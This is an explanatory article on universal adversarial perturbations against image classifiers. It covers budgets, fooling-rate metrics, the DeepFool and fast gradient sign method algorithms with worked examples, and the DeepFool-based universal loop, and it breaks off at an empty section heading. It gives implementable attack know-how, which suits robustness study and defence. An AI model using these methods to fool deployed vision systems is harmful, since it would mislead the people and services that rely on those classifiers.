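# Universal perturbations built with DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, and how often they fool image classifiers

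## What a universal perturbation is and how its success is measured

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern of small pixel changes that, when added to every image, changes an image classifier's answer on most of them. It is a way to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. Researchers found such inputs for neural networks in 2013, and at first they computed a separate alteration for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues asked whether a single alteration could work on nearly all natural images. Their definition and measure of success are still the usual ones.

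### Images, classifiers and gradients

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a colour image h pixels high and w pixels wide as a vector x with 3hw entries, one for each pixel's red, green and blue values. The entries run from 0 to 255 when a file stores them with 8 bits, or from 0 to 1 when the software rescales them. The classifier computes one score per class from this vector, and its label, written C(x), is the class with the highest score. C(x) is the network's prediction, which can differ from the correct label even when the image has not been perturbed.

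Most of the images used in this field come from two public collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The 2012 competition edition of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 images, 50 per class. At the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, each image is a vector of 150,528 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.

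Most of the networks that researchers have attacked with universal perturbations belong to a few families of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and pass the results through many layers.

- AlexNet, its close relative CaffeNet, and VGG-F are the early, shallow ones, with eight layers of weights.
- VGG-16 and VGG-19 are plain stacks of 16 and 19 such layers.
- GoogLeNet and its successors, which go by the name Inception, run filters of several sizes side by side within each block.
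- ResNet adds the input of each block back to its output, which makes much deeper stacks trainable; ResNet-152 has 152 layers.
- DenseNet feeds the output of each layer to all later layers of the same block.
- Vision transformers do without convolutional blocks. They cut the image into patches and use self-attention, a learned weighting of how much each patch draws on every other.

Networks of every family are trained with a loss function, a number that is small when the network's scores favour a given label y and large when they do not. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the pixel values instead. The resulting loss gradient has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Small changes to the image that follow the gradient therefore push the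 network away from the label y. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that backpropagation, the algorithm already used in training, computes this gradient efficiently. DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, the two single-image attacks that the original procedures use to build universal perturbations, both rely on derivatives with respect to pixel values.

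Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has them is commonly called a white-box attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It concedes that this is a very strong assumption and justifies it as a test against the worst case. By contrast, a black-box attacker may only be able to submit images and see the model's answers. On a strict reading of NIST's taxonomy, someone who has the weights but has never seen the training data is a gray-box attacker. Carlini and Wagner require a white-box attacker to know only the architecture and all the parameters. Their definition is more useful for universal perturbations because this is the knowledge needed to compute the gradient.

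### One image, or most images

An untargeted single-image attack starts from one image x and looks for a small change r such that C(x + r) ≠ C(x), where C(x) is the class the classifier assigns to x. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t beforehand and looks for an r such that C(x + r) = t. In both cases r is computed for x, so attacking another image requires a new computation and access to the network again.

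With a universal perturbation v the attacker does the computing once. Attacking a new image then takes one addition, x + v, with no gradient and no further look at the weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put two conditions on v. Let μ be the distribution that natural images come from, and let P be the probability over images x drawn from μ:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P( C(x + v) ≠ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of v, measured in some norm p, to at most ξ. The second requires v to change the label on at least a share 1 − δ of all images, so δ is the largest share on which it may fail. With δ = 0.2, v must change the label on at least four images in five.

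The definition does not set a value for δ, so the experimenter decides what counts as "most images." It does not require v to be the smallest pattern that works, and many different patterns can meet both conditions for the same network. It also does not refer to the correct label. The second condition applies to a whole distribution of images, which nobody can check in full, so any published percentage is an estimate from a finite set.

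### Norms, budgets and relative size

Papers on this subject mostly measure the size of a perturbation with the L2 norm or the L∞ norm. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry. For example, a = (5, −5, 5, 5) and b = (0, 10, 0, 0) are two perturbations of a grey image with four pixels. Both have an L2 norm of 10, since √(25 + 25 + 25 + 25) and √100 both equal 10. The L∞ norm is 5 for a and 10 for b, so an L∞ limit of 6 would allow a and exclude b. An L∞ limit lets every pixel value change by up to that limit, however many of them change, while an L2 limit allows a few large changes or very many small ones.

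On ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set ξ, the limit on the perturbation's norm, to 2,000 for L2 and 10 for L∞, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The average validation image has an L2 norm of about 50,000 and an L∞ norm of about 250, so each limit is about 4% of the average image's norm. If pixel values are rescaled to between 0 and 1, the L∞ limit becomes 10/255, or about 0.04. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) call this value a popular choice in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*.

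The L2 and L∞ budgets allow perturbations of different sizes, even though both are given as 4%. A pattern that changes all 150,528 pixel values by exactly 10, the full L∞ budget, has an L2 norm of 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880. This is nearly twice the L2 budget of 2,000, which would change each pixel value by only about 5 if spread evenly over the image. Fooling rates under the two norms are therefore results for attacks of different sizes.

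A fixed ξ is also hard to interpret on a different dataset. In *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, Hirano and Takemoto (2019) therefore report the relative size ζ, the norm of the perturbation divided by the average norm of an image in the dataset. They give an average L2 norm of 7,381 for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of norm 2,000 would be 27% of that. A ζ of 4% corresponds to a norm of about 295, which is again about 5 levels per pixel value when spread evenly.

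A weakness of relative size is that the same percentage permits a larger L2 perturbation on brighter images, because an image's L2 norm grows with its brightness. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, report average L2 norms of 85,662 for photographs of skin lesions and 15,077 for retinal scans, which are mostly dark. At ζ = 4%, the permitted perturbation has a norm of about 3,430 on the first dataset and about 600 on the second. The average L∞ norms are much closer (237 and 253), since almost any image has at least one pixel value near the maximum.

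These budgets are a proxy for whether a person would notice the perturbation, which researchers in this area don't measure directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose theirs so that the perturbation would be nearly invisible on natural images, and they support this with example pictures. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. A budget is best treated as a convention that makes experiments comparable.

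### Three ways to count success

The fooling rate, which many papers call the fooling ratio, is the share of images for which C(x + v) ≠ C(x). It compares the network's prediction for the perturbed image with its prediction for the original, so it can be computed without correct labels.

The targeted success rate is the share of images for which C(x + v) = t, where t is the class the attacker chose. Hirano and colleagues point out that this rate has a baseline, the share of images that the network assigns to t with no perturbation, which depends on the make-up of the dataset and the network's accuracy. With four equally common classes and a good classifier, the baseline is about 25%.

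Loss of accuracy is the share of images classified correctly before the attack minus the share classified correctly after it.

The three can differ a good deal on the same images. In the invented example below, the attacker's target class is dog.

| Image | Correct label | Before | After | Label changed | In target class | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog | yes | yes | yes | no |
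| 2 | cat | cat | dog | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | bird | bird | dog | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | bird | bird | cat | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | ship | ship | truck | yes | no | yes | no |
| 6 | ship | ship | ship | no | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | dog | dog | dog | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | cat | dog | dog | no | yes | no | no |
| 9 | truck | ship | truck | yes | no | no | yes |
| 10 | deer | deer | dog | yes | yes | yes | no |
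| **Total** | | | | **7** | **6** | **8** | **3** |

The fooling rate is 70% and the targeted success rate 60%. Accuracy falls from 80% to 30%, a loss of 50 percentage points.

The fooling rate counts image 9 as a success for the attacker, even though the network misclassified it before the attack and the perturbation happened to correct it. Images 7 and 8 count towards the targeted success rate, but the network already assigned them to the target class and the perturbation did not change their labels. These two images in ten are the baseline, so the attack itself moved only four images into the target class.

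Fooling rate and loss of accuracy stand in a fixed relation. Every image that goes from right to wrong raises both. An image that goes from wrong to right raises the fooling rate and reduces the loss of accuracy, and one that goes from one wrong label to another raises the fooling rate alone. The fooling rate can therefore never be smaller than the loss of accuracy in percentage points, and the gap can be wide when the network was mediocre to begin with. The VGG-16 network that Hirano and Takemoto used for ImageNet has a test accuracy of 71.6%. No attack can cost it more than 71.6 points of accuracy, while its fooling rate could in principle reach 100%. (With very few classes the fooling rate can run into a ceiling too, if the perturbation drives every image into one class.)

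Loss of accuracy can also be measured in two ways, in percentage points or relative to the accuracy on clean images. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports relative drops. For the ten images above, a loss of 50 points from a clean accuracy of 80% is a relative drop of 62.5%. A reader who mistakes a relative drop for a fooling rate or a loss in points will misjudge the attack.

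### Random controls and held-out images

Any pattern will change some labels if it is large enough, so a fooling rate is hard to interpret without a control for size. Experimenters usually take a vector with the same norm as the universal perturbation but a random direction, add it to the same images and measure its fooling rate. The amount by which the universal perturbation's rate exceeds the control's is due to its direction.

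Goodfellow and colleagues use a single linear unit to explain why a chosen perturbation should have more effect than random noise of the same size. The unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose each input may change by at most ε and the weights have average magnitude m. If every input changes by ε with the same sign as its weight, the output shifts by εmn. With zero-mean random noise, the contributions cancel on average. If the weights all have magnitude m and each input moves up or down by ε at random, the output typically shifts by about εm√n, which is smaller by a factor of √n. For an ImageNet image, √n is about 388. A deep network is not a linear unit, so this factor does not carry over, but the argument shows why a perturbation's direction can matter far more than its size.

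The other precaution is to measure the fooling rate on images outside the crafting set X, the images from which the attacker computes the perturbation. A universal perturbation on ImageNet has 150,528 adjustable values, so it might fit peculiarities of X and have no effect on other images, and a rate measured on X alone cannot rule this out. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore craft on 10,000 images from the ImageNet training set, ten per class on average, and report separate fooling rates for X and for the 50,000 validation images. The validation rate is the one that tests universality. Hirano and Takemoto also test on separate images, but for ImageNet they take both sets from the validation set, with 40,000 images for crafting and the other 10,000 for testing. Their test is slightly different because the attacker uses none of the network's training images.

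Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) still use the older protocol in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. They craft perturbations on 10,000 training images, limit the L∞ norm to 10/255, and report the fooling ratio on the 50,000 validation images. Their target models are AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet-152.

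## DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method on a single image

The original universal attacks go through the crafting set X image by image, computing perturbations with DeepFool or the fast gradient sign method and adding them up. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's predicted label, whereas the fast gradient sign method fixes the perturbation's size beforehand and looks for the one that raises the loss most.

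### DeepFool on a linear classifier

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) begins with the simplest case, a classifier with two classes and one linear score, f(x) = w·x + b. The sign of the score determines the label. The points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, a straight line if x has two entries and a flat surface (a hyperplane) if it has more.

A perturbation r brings x exactly to the boundary if w·r = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is at most ‖w‖‖r‖, where both norms are L2 norms. So no r shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖ can reach the boundary, and only an r parallel to w gets there at that length:

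r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

This is the perpendicular from x to the boundary, and its length is the distance between them.

With more than two classes, each class k has its own linear score f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k. Suppose the classifier assigns x to class c. The boundary between c and a rival class k lies where f_k = f_c, and the difference f_k − f_c is itself a linear score, with weights w_k − w_c. The two-class formula therefore works for each rival separately, and the distance to the boundary with class k is

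d_k = |f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖w_k − w_c‖

DeepFool computes this distance for every other class and moves x to the nearest boundary, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, if one class trails by 2 points and its weight difference has norm 1, its boundary is at distance 2. If another class trails by 3 points and its weight difference has norm 3, its boundary is at distance 1, so DeepFool moves x to the boundary of the class that trails by 3.

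### Repeating the step on a deep network

A deep network's scores are not linear, and its boundaries curve. DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current point, takes the step that would be right for the approximation, and then makes a new approximation at the point where it has arrived. Write x₀ for the original image and c for its label C(x₀). At the point xᵢ the algorithm does the following:

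1. It computes the gradients of the class scores with respect to the pixel values.
2. For each rival class k it forms w′_k = ∇f_k(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ) and f′_k = f_k(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ), which play the part of the weights and the score in the linear case.
3. It picks the class l for which |f′_l| / ‖w′_l‖ is smallest.
4. It adds rᵢ = |f′_l| w′_l / ‖w′_l‖² to the point.
5. It stops if the network's label has changed, and otherwise returns to the first step.

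The output is the sum of all the steps rᵢ. For two classes, the algorithm is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function of many variables. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that fewer than three iterations usually sufficed. They also pointed out that the algorithm is greedy, since it takes the best step for the current approximation without looking further ahead, and that it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation.

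The formula gives a step to the boundary, where two scores tie, so the iterations can converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it. To cross it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. Later papers apply this overshoot factor at different stages. Longari (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, applies it to each step separately. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses DeepFool to measure the robustness of image classifiers, with at most 100 iterations. It keeps η = 0.02 but multiplies the accumulated perturbation by the factor at every iteration.

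*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) proves that DeepFool's iterations converge to a point on the decision boundary if there is a boundary point close enough to the image, the gradient changes slowly enough around the image, and its norm never falls below some positive value there. The proof covers only two classes, and the point reached need not be the nearest one on the boundary.

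DeepFool also has an L∞ version. The algorithm then picks the class l with the smallest |f′_l| / ‖w′_l‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and takes the step

rᵢ = (|f′_l| / ‖w′_l‖₁) · sign(w′_l)

Here sign replaces each entry of a vector with +1 or −1 (or 0 for a zero entry). Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, as in the fast gradient sign method.

### The fast gradient sign method

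Let J(x, y) be the loss of the network for image x and label y, and let g be its gradient with respect to the pixel values. For a small perturbation r,

J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·r

The attacker wants to make g·r as large as possible while changing no pixel value by more than ε. The product g·r is a sum with one term per pixel value, and the limit applies to each value separately, so each term can be maximised on its own. A positive entry of g calls for a change of +ε and a negative entry for −ε:

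r = ε · sign(g)

The approximate loss rises by ε‖g‖₁, the most that any perturbation within the L∞ limit can raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues note that for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds exactly the most damaging perturbation within the limit. For deep networks, whether it does so depends on the approximation holding over the whole step. They expected the approximation to hold well enough because designers choose components that behave almost linearly, such as rectified linear units, to make networks easier to train.

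Pixel values in x + r can fall outside the permitted range, for instance below 0 or above 255, so implementations clip them to that range.

If the limit applies to the L2 norm instead, the best direction is that of the gradient itself, again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

r = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The approximate loss then rises by ε‖g‖₂. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses the name "fast gradient sign method" only for the L∞ case and calls the general method, without the sign, the "fast gradient method".

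For a targeted attack the attacker puts the chosen class t in place of y and lowers the loss instead of raising it, so the sign is reversed:

r = −ε · sign(∇J(x, t))

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as a single step of gradient descent towards the image within ε of x that the network would most readily assign to t. Any class can serve as t. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) uses either a random class or the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the image. It also repeats the least-likely-class step many times with a small step size, and reports that the network then misclassifies more than 99% of the resulting images. This requires a gradient for each step instead of the single gradient the original method needs.

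### A worked example

Suppose an image has two pixel values, x = (3, 4), and a linear classifier computes the score w·x + b with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, so the classifier assigns x to the positive class.

For DeepFool, ‖w‖² = 25, and the step is r = −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), with an L2 norm of 4. The new point, (0.6, 0.8), lies exactly on the boundary because its score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. Multiplying r by 1.02 gives (−2.448, −3.264), which lowers the score to −0.4 and changes the label.

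For the fast gradient sign method, we use the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−f(x))), which is small when the score is strongly positive. Its gradient with respect to x is a negative multiple of w, so the signs of its entries are (−1, −1). At a score of 20, the entries are smaller than a hundred-millionth in magnitude, but the method uses only their signs. A step of ε lowers both pixel values by ε and the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 20/7, or about 2.86, and any larger ε changes the label.

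| | Change to x | L2 norm | L∞ norm | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, no overshoot | (−2.4, −3.2) | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0 |
| DeepFool, overshoot 0.02 | (−2.448, −3.264) | 4.08 | 3.26 | −0.4 |
| Sign method, ε = 20/7 | (−2.86, −2.86) | 4.04 | 2.86 | 0 |
| Sign method, ε = 2 | (−2, −2) | 2.83 | 2.00 | 6 |
| Sign method, ε = 4 | (−4, −4) | 5.66 | 4.00 | −8 |

Each method's formula is optimal for a different norm, so DeepFool's path is the shortest in L2 and the sign method's is the smallest in L∞. The L2 version of the fast gradient method with ε = 4 would reach the same point as DeepFool, and the L∞ version of DeepFool would compute the value 20/7 itself. So on a linear two-class problem, the choice of norm fixes the direction, and the methods differ only in how they set the length. DeepFool computes the length from the score, while the fast gradient sign method requires the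 attacker to choose ε, which may be too small (ε = 2) or much larger than necessary (ε = 4).

The two L2 norms are almost equal here because the two weights are almost equal. In general, the sign method's path to the boundary is longer than the shortest one by a factor of √n‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, where n is the number of pixel values. The factor is 1 if all weights have the same magnitude and grows as the magnitudes become more uneven. For 100 pixel values, with ten weights of magnitude 1 and the rest close to zero, the factor is about 3.2.

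### Cost and guarantees

The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient per image regardless of the number of classes, while DeepFool computes one for each class it considers, at every iteration. *Tailoring adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for targeted class manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepFool's time complexity as O(NC) for N iterations and C classes. On ImageNet that would mean about a thousand gradients per iteration, so implementations limit the number of classes considered. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists this number as one of DeepFool's settings. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues count only 23 gradient computations per image for DeepFool on an ImageNet ResNet-50, which is possible only if the search covers a small fraction of the 1,000 classes.

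DeepFool computes more gradients than the sign method, but it checks the label after every step and continues until the label changes. The sign method stops after one step, whether or not the label has changed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets the sign method could not reach 100% misclassification even with a very large ε, presumably because the gradient at x poorly predicts how the network behaves far from x.

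DeepFool's stopping rule doesn't guarantee success either, since an implementation must eventually stop even if it hasn't fooled the classifier. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that DeepFool fools the ImageNet ResNet-50 on 99.1% of images. They report 93.4% for a network trained to resist attacks on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

### What the founding papers reported

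Goodfellow and colleagues tested the sign method mainly on MNIST. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, a linear classifier with one score per class misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed test images. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% on those errors. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but those images had been preprocessed in a way that makes this ε not directly comparable to the MNIST value.

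These are error rates against the correct labels, and the perturbations were large. An ε of 0.25 is about 64 levels on the 0–255 scale, while universal perturbations are usually limited to 10. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this size is acceptable because MNIST images are nearly black and white, so people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, they demonstrated the method on a single photograph, which GoogLeNet classified as a panda before a perturbation of ε = 0.007 and as a gibbon after it.

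In the DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two methods. For each network, they ran the sign method with the smallest ε that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. They divided the norm of each perturbation by the norm of its image and averaged these ratios. The table gives the averages as percentages, along with the time for one image. LeNet is a small early convolutional network, and Network in Network is somewhat deeper.

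| Network and dataset | DeepFool, L2 | Sign method, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ | Sign method, L∞ | DeepFool, time | Sign method, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 100% | 10% | 26% | 110 ms | 20 ms |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% | 39% | 4% | 11% | 50 ms | 10 ms |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1,100 ms | 180 ms |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 220 ms | 50 ms |
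| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | – | – | 510 ms | 50 ms |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | – | – | 800 ms | 80 ms |

DeepFool took four to ten times as long as the fast gradient sign method and produced L2 perturbations 3.5 to 25 times smaller. The slower optimisation method that researchers used to find the first adversarial examples produced perturbations of 2.4% on Network in Network, about the same size as DeepFool's, but took more than 50 seconds per image.

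The comparison somewhat overstates DeepFool's advantage. The sign method used a single ε for the whole dataset, so easy images received the same large step as hard ones, while DeepFool fitted the length to each image. The sign method is also not optimal for the L2 norm, which the comparison used. Under the L∞ norm, with the matching version of DeepFool, the gap shrinks to a factor of about two to three. An attacker could narrow it further by searching for the smallest ε that works on each image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) mentions this option but notes that the search stays on the line set by the sign vector.

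Universal perturbations are usually limited to 4% of an average image's norm. For the two networks in the ImageNet rows, that limit is roughly fifteen to twenty times the average perturbation DeepFool needs to change one image's label, and about the size of the sign method's step.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained the smaller networks for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on perturbed images. With DeepFool's perturbations, the MNIST networks became about 50% more robust and Network in Network about 40%, and test errors fell slightly. With the sign method's perturbations, the test error of Network in Network rose from 11.5% to 21.2%. They attribute this rise to the excessive size of the perturbations, and found that training also helped less when they magnified DeepFool's perturbations two or three times. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues had instead lowered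 a maxout network's error from 0.94% to 0.84% by using the sign method in training. Their loss function included both clean and perturbed images, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### How short DeepFool's perturbations are

In 2015 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues believed that DeepFool's perturbations were good approximations of the shortest ones. Measurements on later networks support this less. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked DeepFool's perturbations for two properties that the shortest perturbation must have.

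The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label must end on the decision boundary, so shrinking it even slightly restores the original label. Shrinking DeepFool's perturbations step by step for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reduced the fooling rate sharply only at around 90% of their original length. Typical perturbations were therefore about a tenth too long, five times the 2% that the overshoot factor adds.

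It must also meet the boundary at a right angle, so the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbation's endpoint should be 1. DeepFool came close on LeNet, with a cosine of 0.89. The cosine was 0.14 on ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees, and 0.21 on a 28-layer wide ResNet, so on these two networks DeepFool's perturbations were nearly parallel to the boundary where they reached it.

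SuperDeepFool corrects the direction of DeepFool's perturbation. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient at that point, and projects the perturbation onto the direction of the gradient. This usually takes the image back across the boundary, and the cycle starts again. On the wide ResNet, the median L2 norm fell from 0.26 to 0.09, with pixel values from 0 to 1, while the average number of gradients rose from 14 to 25. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the norm fell from 0.31 to 0.09 and the number of gradients rose from 23 to 37. DeepFool's perturbations on networks of this kind are therefore about three times as long as necessary. The extra length is a serious fault in a measure of robustness but matters less in an attack, where a longer perturbation still changes the label.

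According to *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, the fast gradient sign method is also weak by modern standards but still highly effective against networks not trained to resist attacks.

### Targeted versions of DeepFool

DeepFool as published is untargeted, because it always heads for the nearest boundary. The CleverHans report states flatly that it cannot work with a target class. The change needed is small, however. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) obtains a targeted version by moving towards the chosen class t at every iteration, whichever boundary is nearest. The step becomes

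rᵢ = |f′_t| w′_t / ‖w′_t‖²

and the loop runs until the network's label is t.

In master's-level work on the same idea, Gajjar (2022) gave the name Targeted DeepFool to two algorithms. As Labib and colleagues describe them, the basic algorithm steps towards the target's boundary until the label is t or the perturbation reaches a preset limit. The recursive one restarts from the altered image if the basic one gets stuck. The basic one can get stuck because the length of its step depends on the gap between the target's score and the original class's score. The step shrinks to almost nothing once the two scores are level, even if a third class scores higher than both.

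Labib and colleagues criticise Gajjar's method for its low success rate and propose Enhanced Targeted DeepFool. It drops the comparison between classes, which reduces the computational complexity from O(NC) to O(N). It also adds a minimum confidence, so the loop continues until the network assigns t at least the probability the attacker chose. They tested it with eleven networks on six datasets and found AlexNet and a vision transformer comparatively hard to attack. The targeted step is the one from 2020, so the minimum confidence is the more distinctive addition. A targeted perturbation will usually be longer than an untargeted one, since the chosen class is rarely the nearest.

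### Why one image's perturbation can affect another

Both methods compute a perturbation from a single image, yet Goodfellow and colleagues already noticed that the perturbations carry over to other clean images. They explained this by proposing that the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact starting point. When they varied ε along the sign method's direction for an MNIST digit, the classifier gave wrong labels over long unbroken ranges of ε, rather than in isolated pockets that would have suggested chance.

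In the linear example, DeepFool's perturbation with overshoot, (−2.448, −3.264), lowers the score of every point by 20.4. It therefore changes the label of every image with a score between 0 and 20.4. Images with a negative score only move further from the boundary, and no multiple of the same perturbation can change labels on both sides. This limit is less strict with many classes and curved boundaries, but Goodfellow and colleagues remark that even for a linear classifier with several classes, one perturbation can't usually align with the weights of every class. A single inner step therefore gives at best a partial universal perturbation, so the outer loop has to combine steps from many images.

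## The DeepFool-based procedure and its results on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues combine DeepFool's steps in a short loop, given as Algorithm 1 in their paper. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* calls this procedure UAP-DeepFool to distinguish it from later universal attacks, one of which replaces DeepFool with another single-image attack.

### The outer loop

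The attacker supplies the crafting set X with its m images, the classifier, a norm, the budget ξ and the tolerated failure rate δ. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Set v = 0.
2. Take the next image xᵢ from X and compare C(xᵢ + v) with C(xᵢ). If the labels differ, v already fools this image, so skip it.
3. If the labels agree, run DeepFool from the point xᵢ + v. It returns a small step Δvᵢ for which C(xᵢ + v + Δvᵢ) ≠ C(xᵢ).
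4. Replace v with the projection of v + Δvᵢ, which respects the budget.
5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on all of X. If it exceeds 1 − δ, stop and output v. Otherwise start another pass.

In step 3, DeepFool starts from xᵢ + v, so Δvᵢ is only the extra change needed to fool the classifier on that image. A later step, or the projection, can restore the original labels of images on which v fooled the classifier earlier, which is one reason the procedure needs several passes. It may also never end, because there may be no pattern within the budget that reaches the target rate.

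Each pass runs DeepFool at most m times. DeepFool took 510 milliseconds per image on CaffeNet in 2015, so a pass over 10,000 images would take up to 85 minutes at that speed. Later passes are faster because v already fools most images, and the loop skips those. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues attribute the procedure's slow convergence to its handling of one image at a time, and they rank DeepFool among the slower single-image attacks.

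### Projection

The projection of v is the point within the budget that lies closest to v in L2 distance, whichever norm the budget uses. The paper leaves it at this definition, but a formula for each norm follows easily. For an L2 budget,

P(v) = v · min(1, ξ/‖v‖₂)

By the triangle inequality, every point within the budget is at least ‖v‖₂ − ξ away from v, and shortening v to length ξ gives a point at exactly that distance. For an L∞ budget, each entry vⱼ becomes

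P(v)ⱼ = max(−ξ, min(ξ, vⱼ))

As with the sign method, the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so clipping each entry gives the closest point within the limit. With ξ = 10, for example, (12, 3, −15) becomes (10, 3, −10).

The L2 projection shortens v without changing its direction, while the L∞ projection usually changes the direction too. Algorithm 1 defines the inner step as the one with the smallest L2 norm, whether the limit on v is in L2 or L∞. With an L∞ limit, the inner step and the projection therefore use different norms.

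### The loop on a linear classifier

This calculation uses the linear classifier from the DeepFool example, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The crafting set has three points, (1, 3), (3, 4) and (5, 5), with scores of 10, 20 and 30. Since ‖w‖ = 5, the points lie at distances 2, 4 and 6 from the boundary. The perturbation's L2 norm can be at most 5, and the calculation omits DeepFool's small overshoot.

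| Point | Score at x | Score at x + v | Step added | Norm of the sum | v after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 10 | 10 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| (3, 4) | 20 | 10 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) |
| (5, 5) | 30 | 10 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 6 | (−3, −4) |

Each step has length 2, because the earlier steps have already lowered the next point's score. The sum after the third step exceeds the budget, so the projection cuts it back to norm 5. The final v = (−3, −4) lowers every score by 25, so the three points end at −15, −5 and 5, and the third keeps its label. A second pass would add a step of length 1 for the third point, and the projection would remove it again. Since only two of the three points change label, the loop stops after the first pass if the target is 60% and never stops if it is 80%.

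A fourth point, (−3, 1), scores −10 and belongs to the negative class. The perturbation v = (−3, −4) lowers its score to −35, so its distance from the boundary grows from 2 to 7. If this point comes last in X, DeepFool adds (4.2, 5.6) to bring it to the boundary, and v becomes (1.2, 1.6). That raises every score by 10 and returns the first three points to their original labels. In every pass, v fools two of the four points just before this last step and only the fourth point after it, once the overshoot has carried that point across the boundary. If the fourth point comes first instead, each pass ends at (−3, −4), with two of the four fooled. The loop keeps the last v rather than the best one it found, so the order of the images can change the result.

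With a linear two-class classifier, the universal perturbation v, like a single DeepFool step, cannot fool points on both sides of the boundary. This holds whatever order the procedure visits the points in and however large v may be. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that v can therefore fool at most half the points if the classes are balanced. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a perturbation that pushes every image into one class fails only on the images already in that class, about one in a thousand.

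Conflicting steps also cause problems in practice. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes a variant by Dai and Shu that gives priority to steps similar in direction to the previous one, even when they are not the shortest. Dai and Shu report a fooling rate 9% higher than with the original loop.

### Fooling rates on ImageNet

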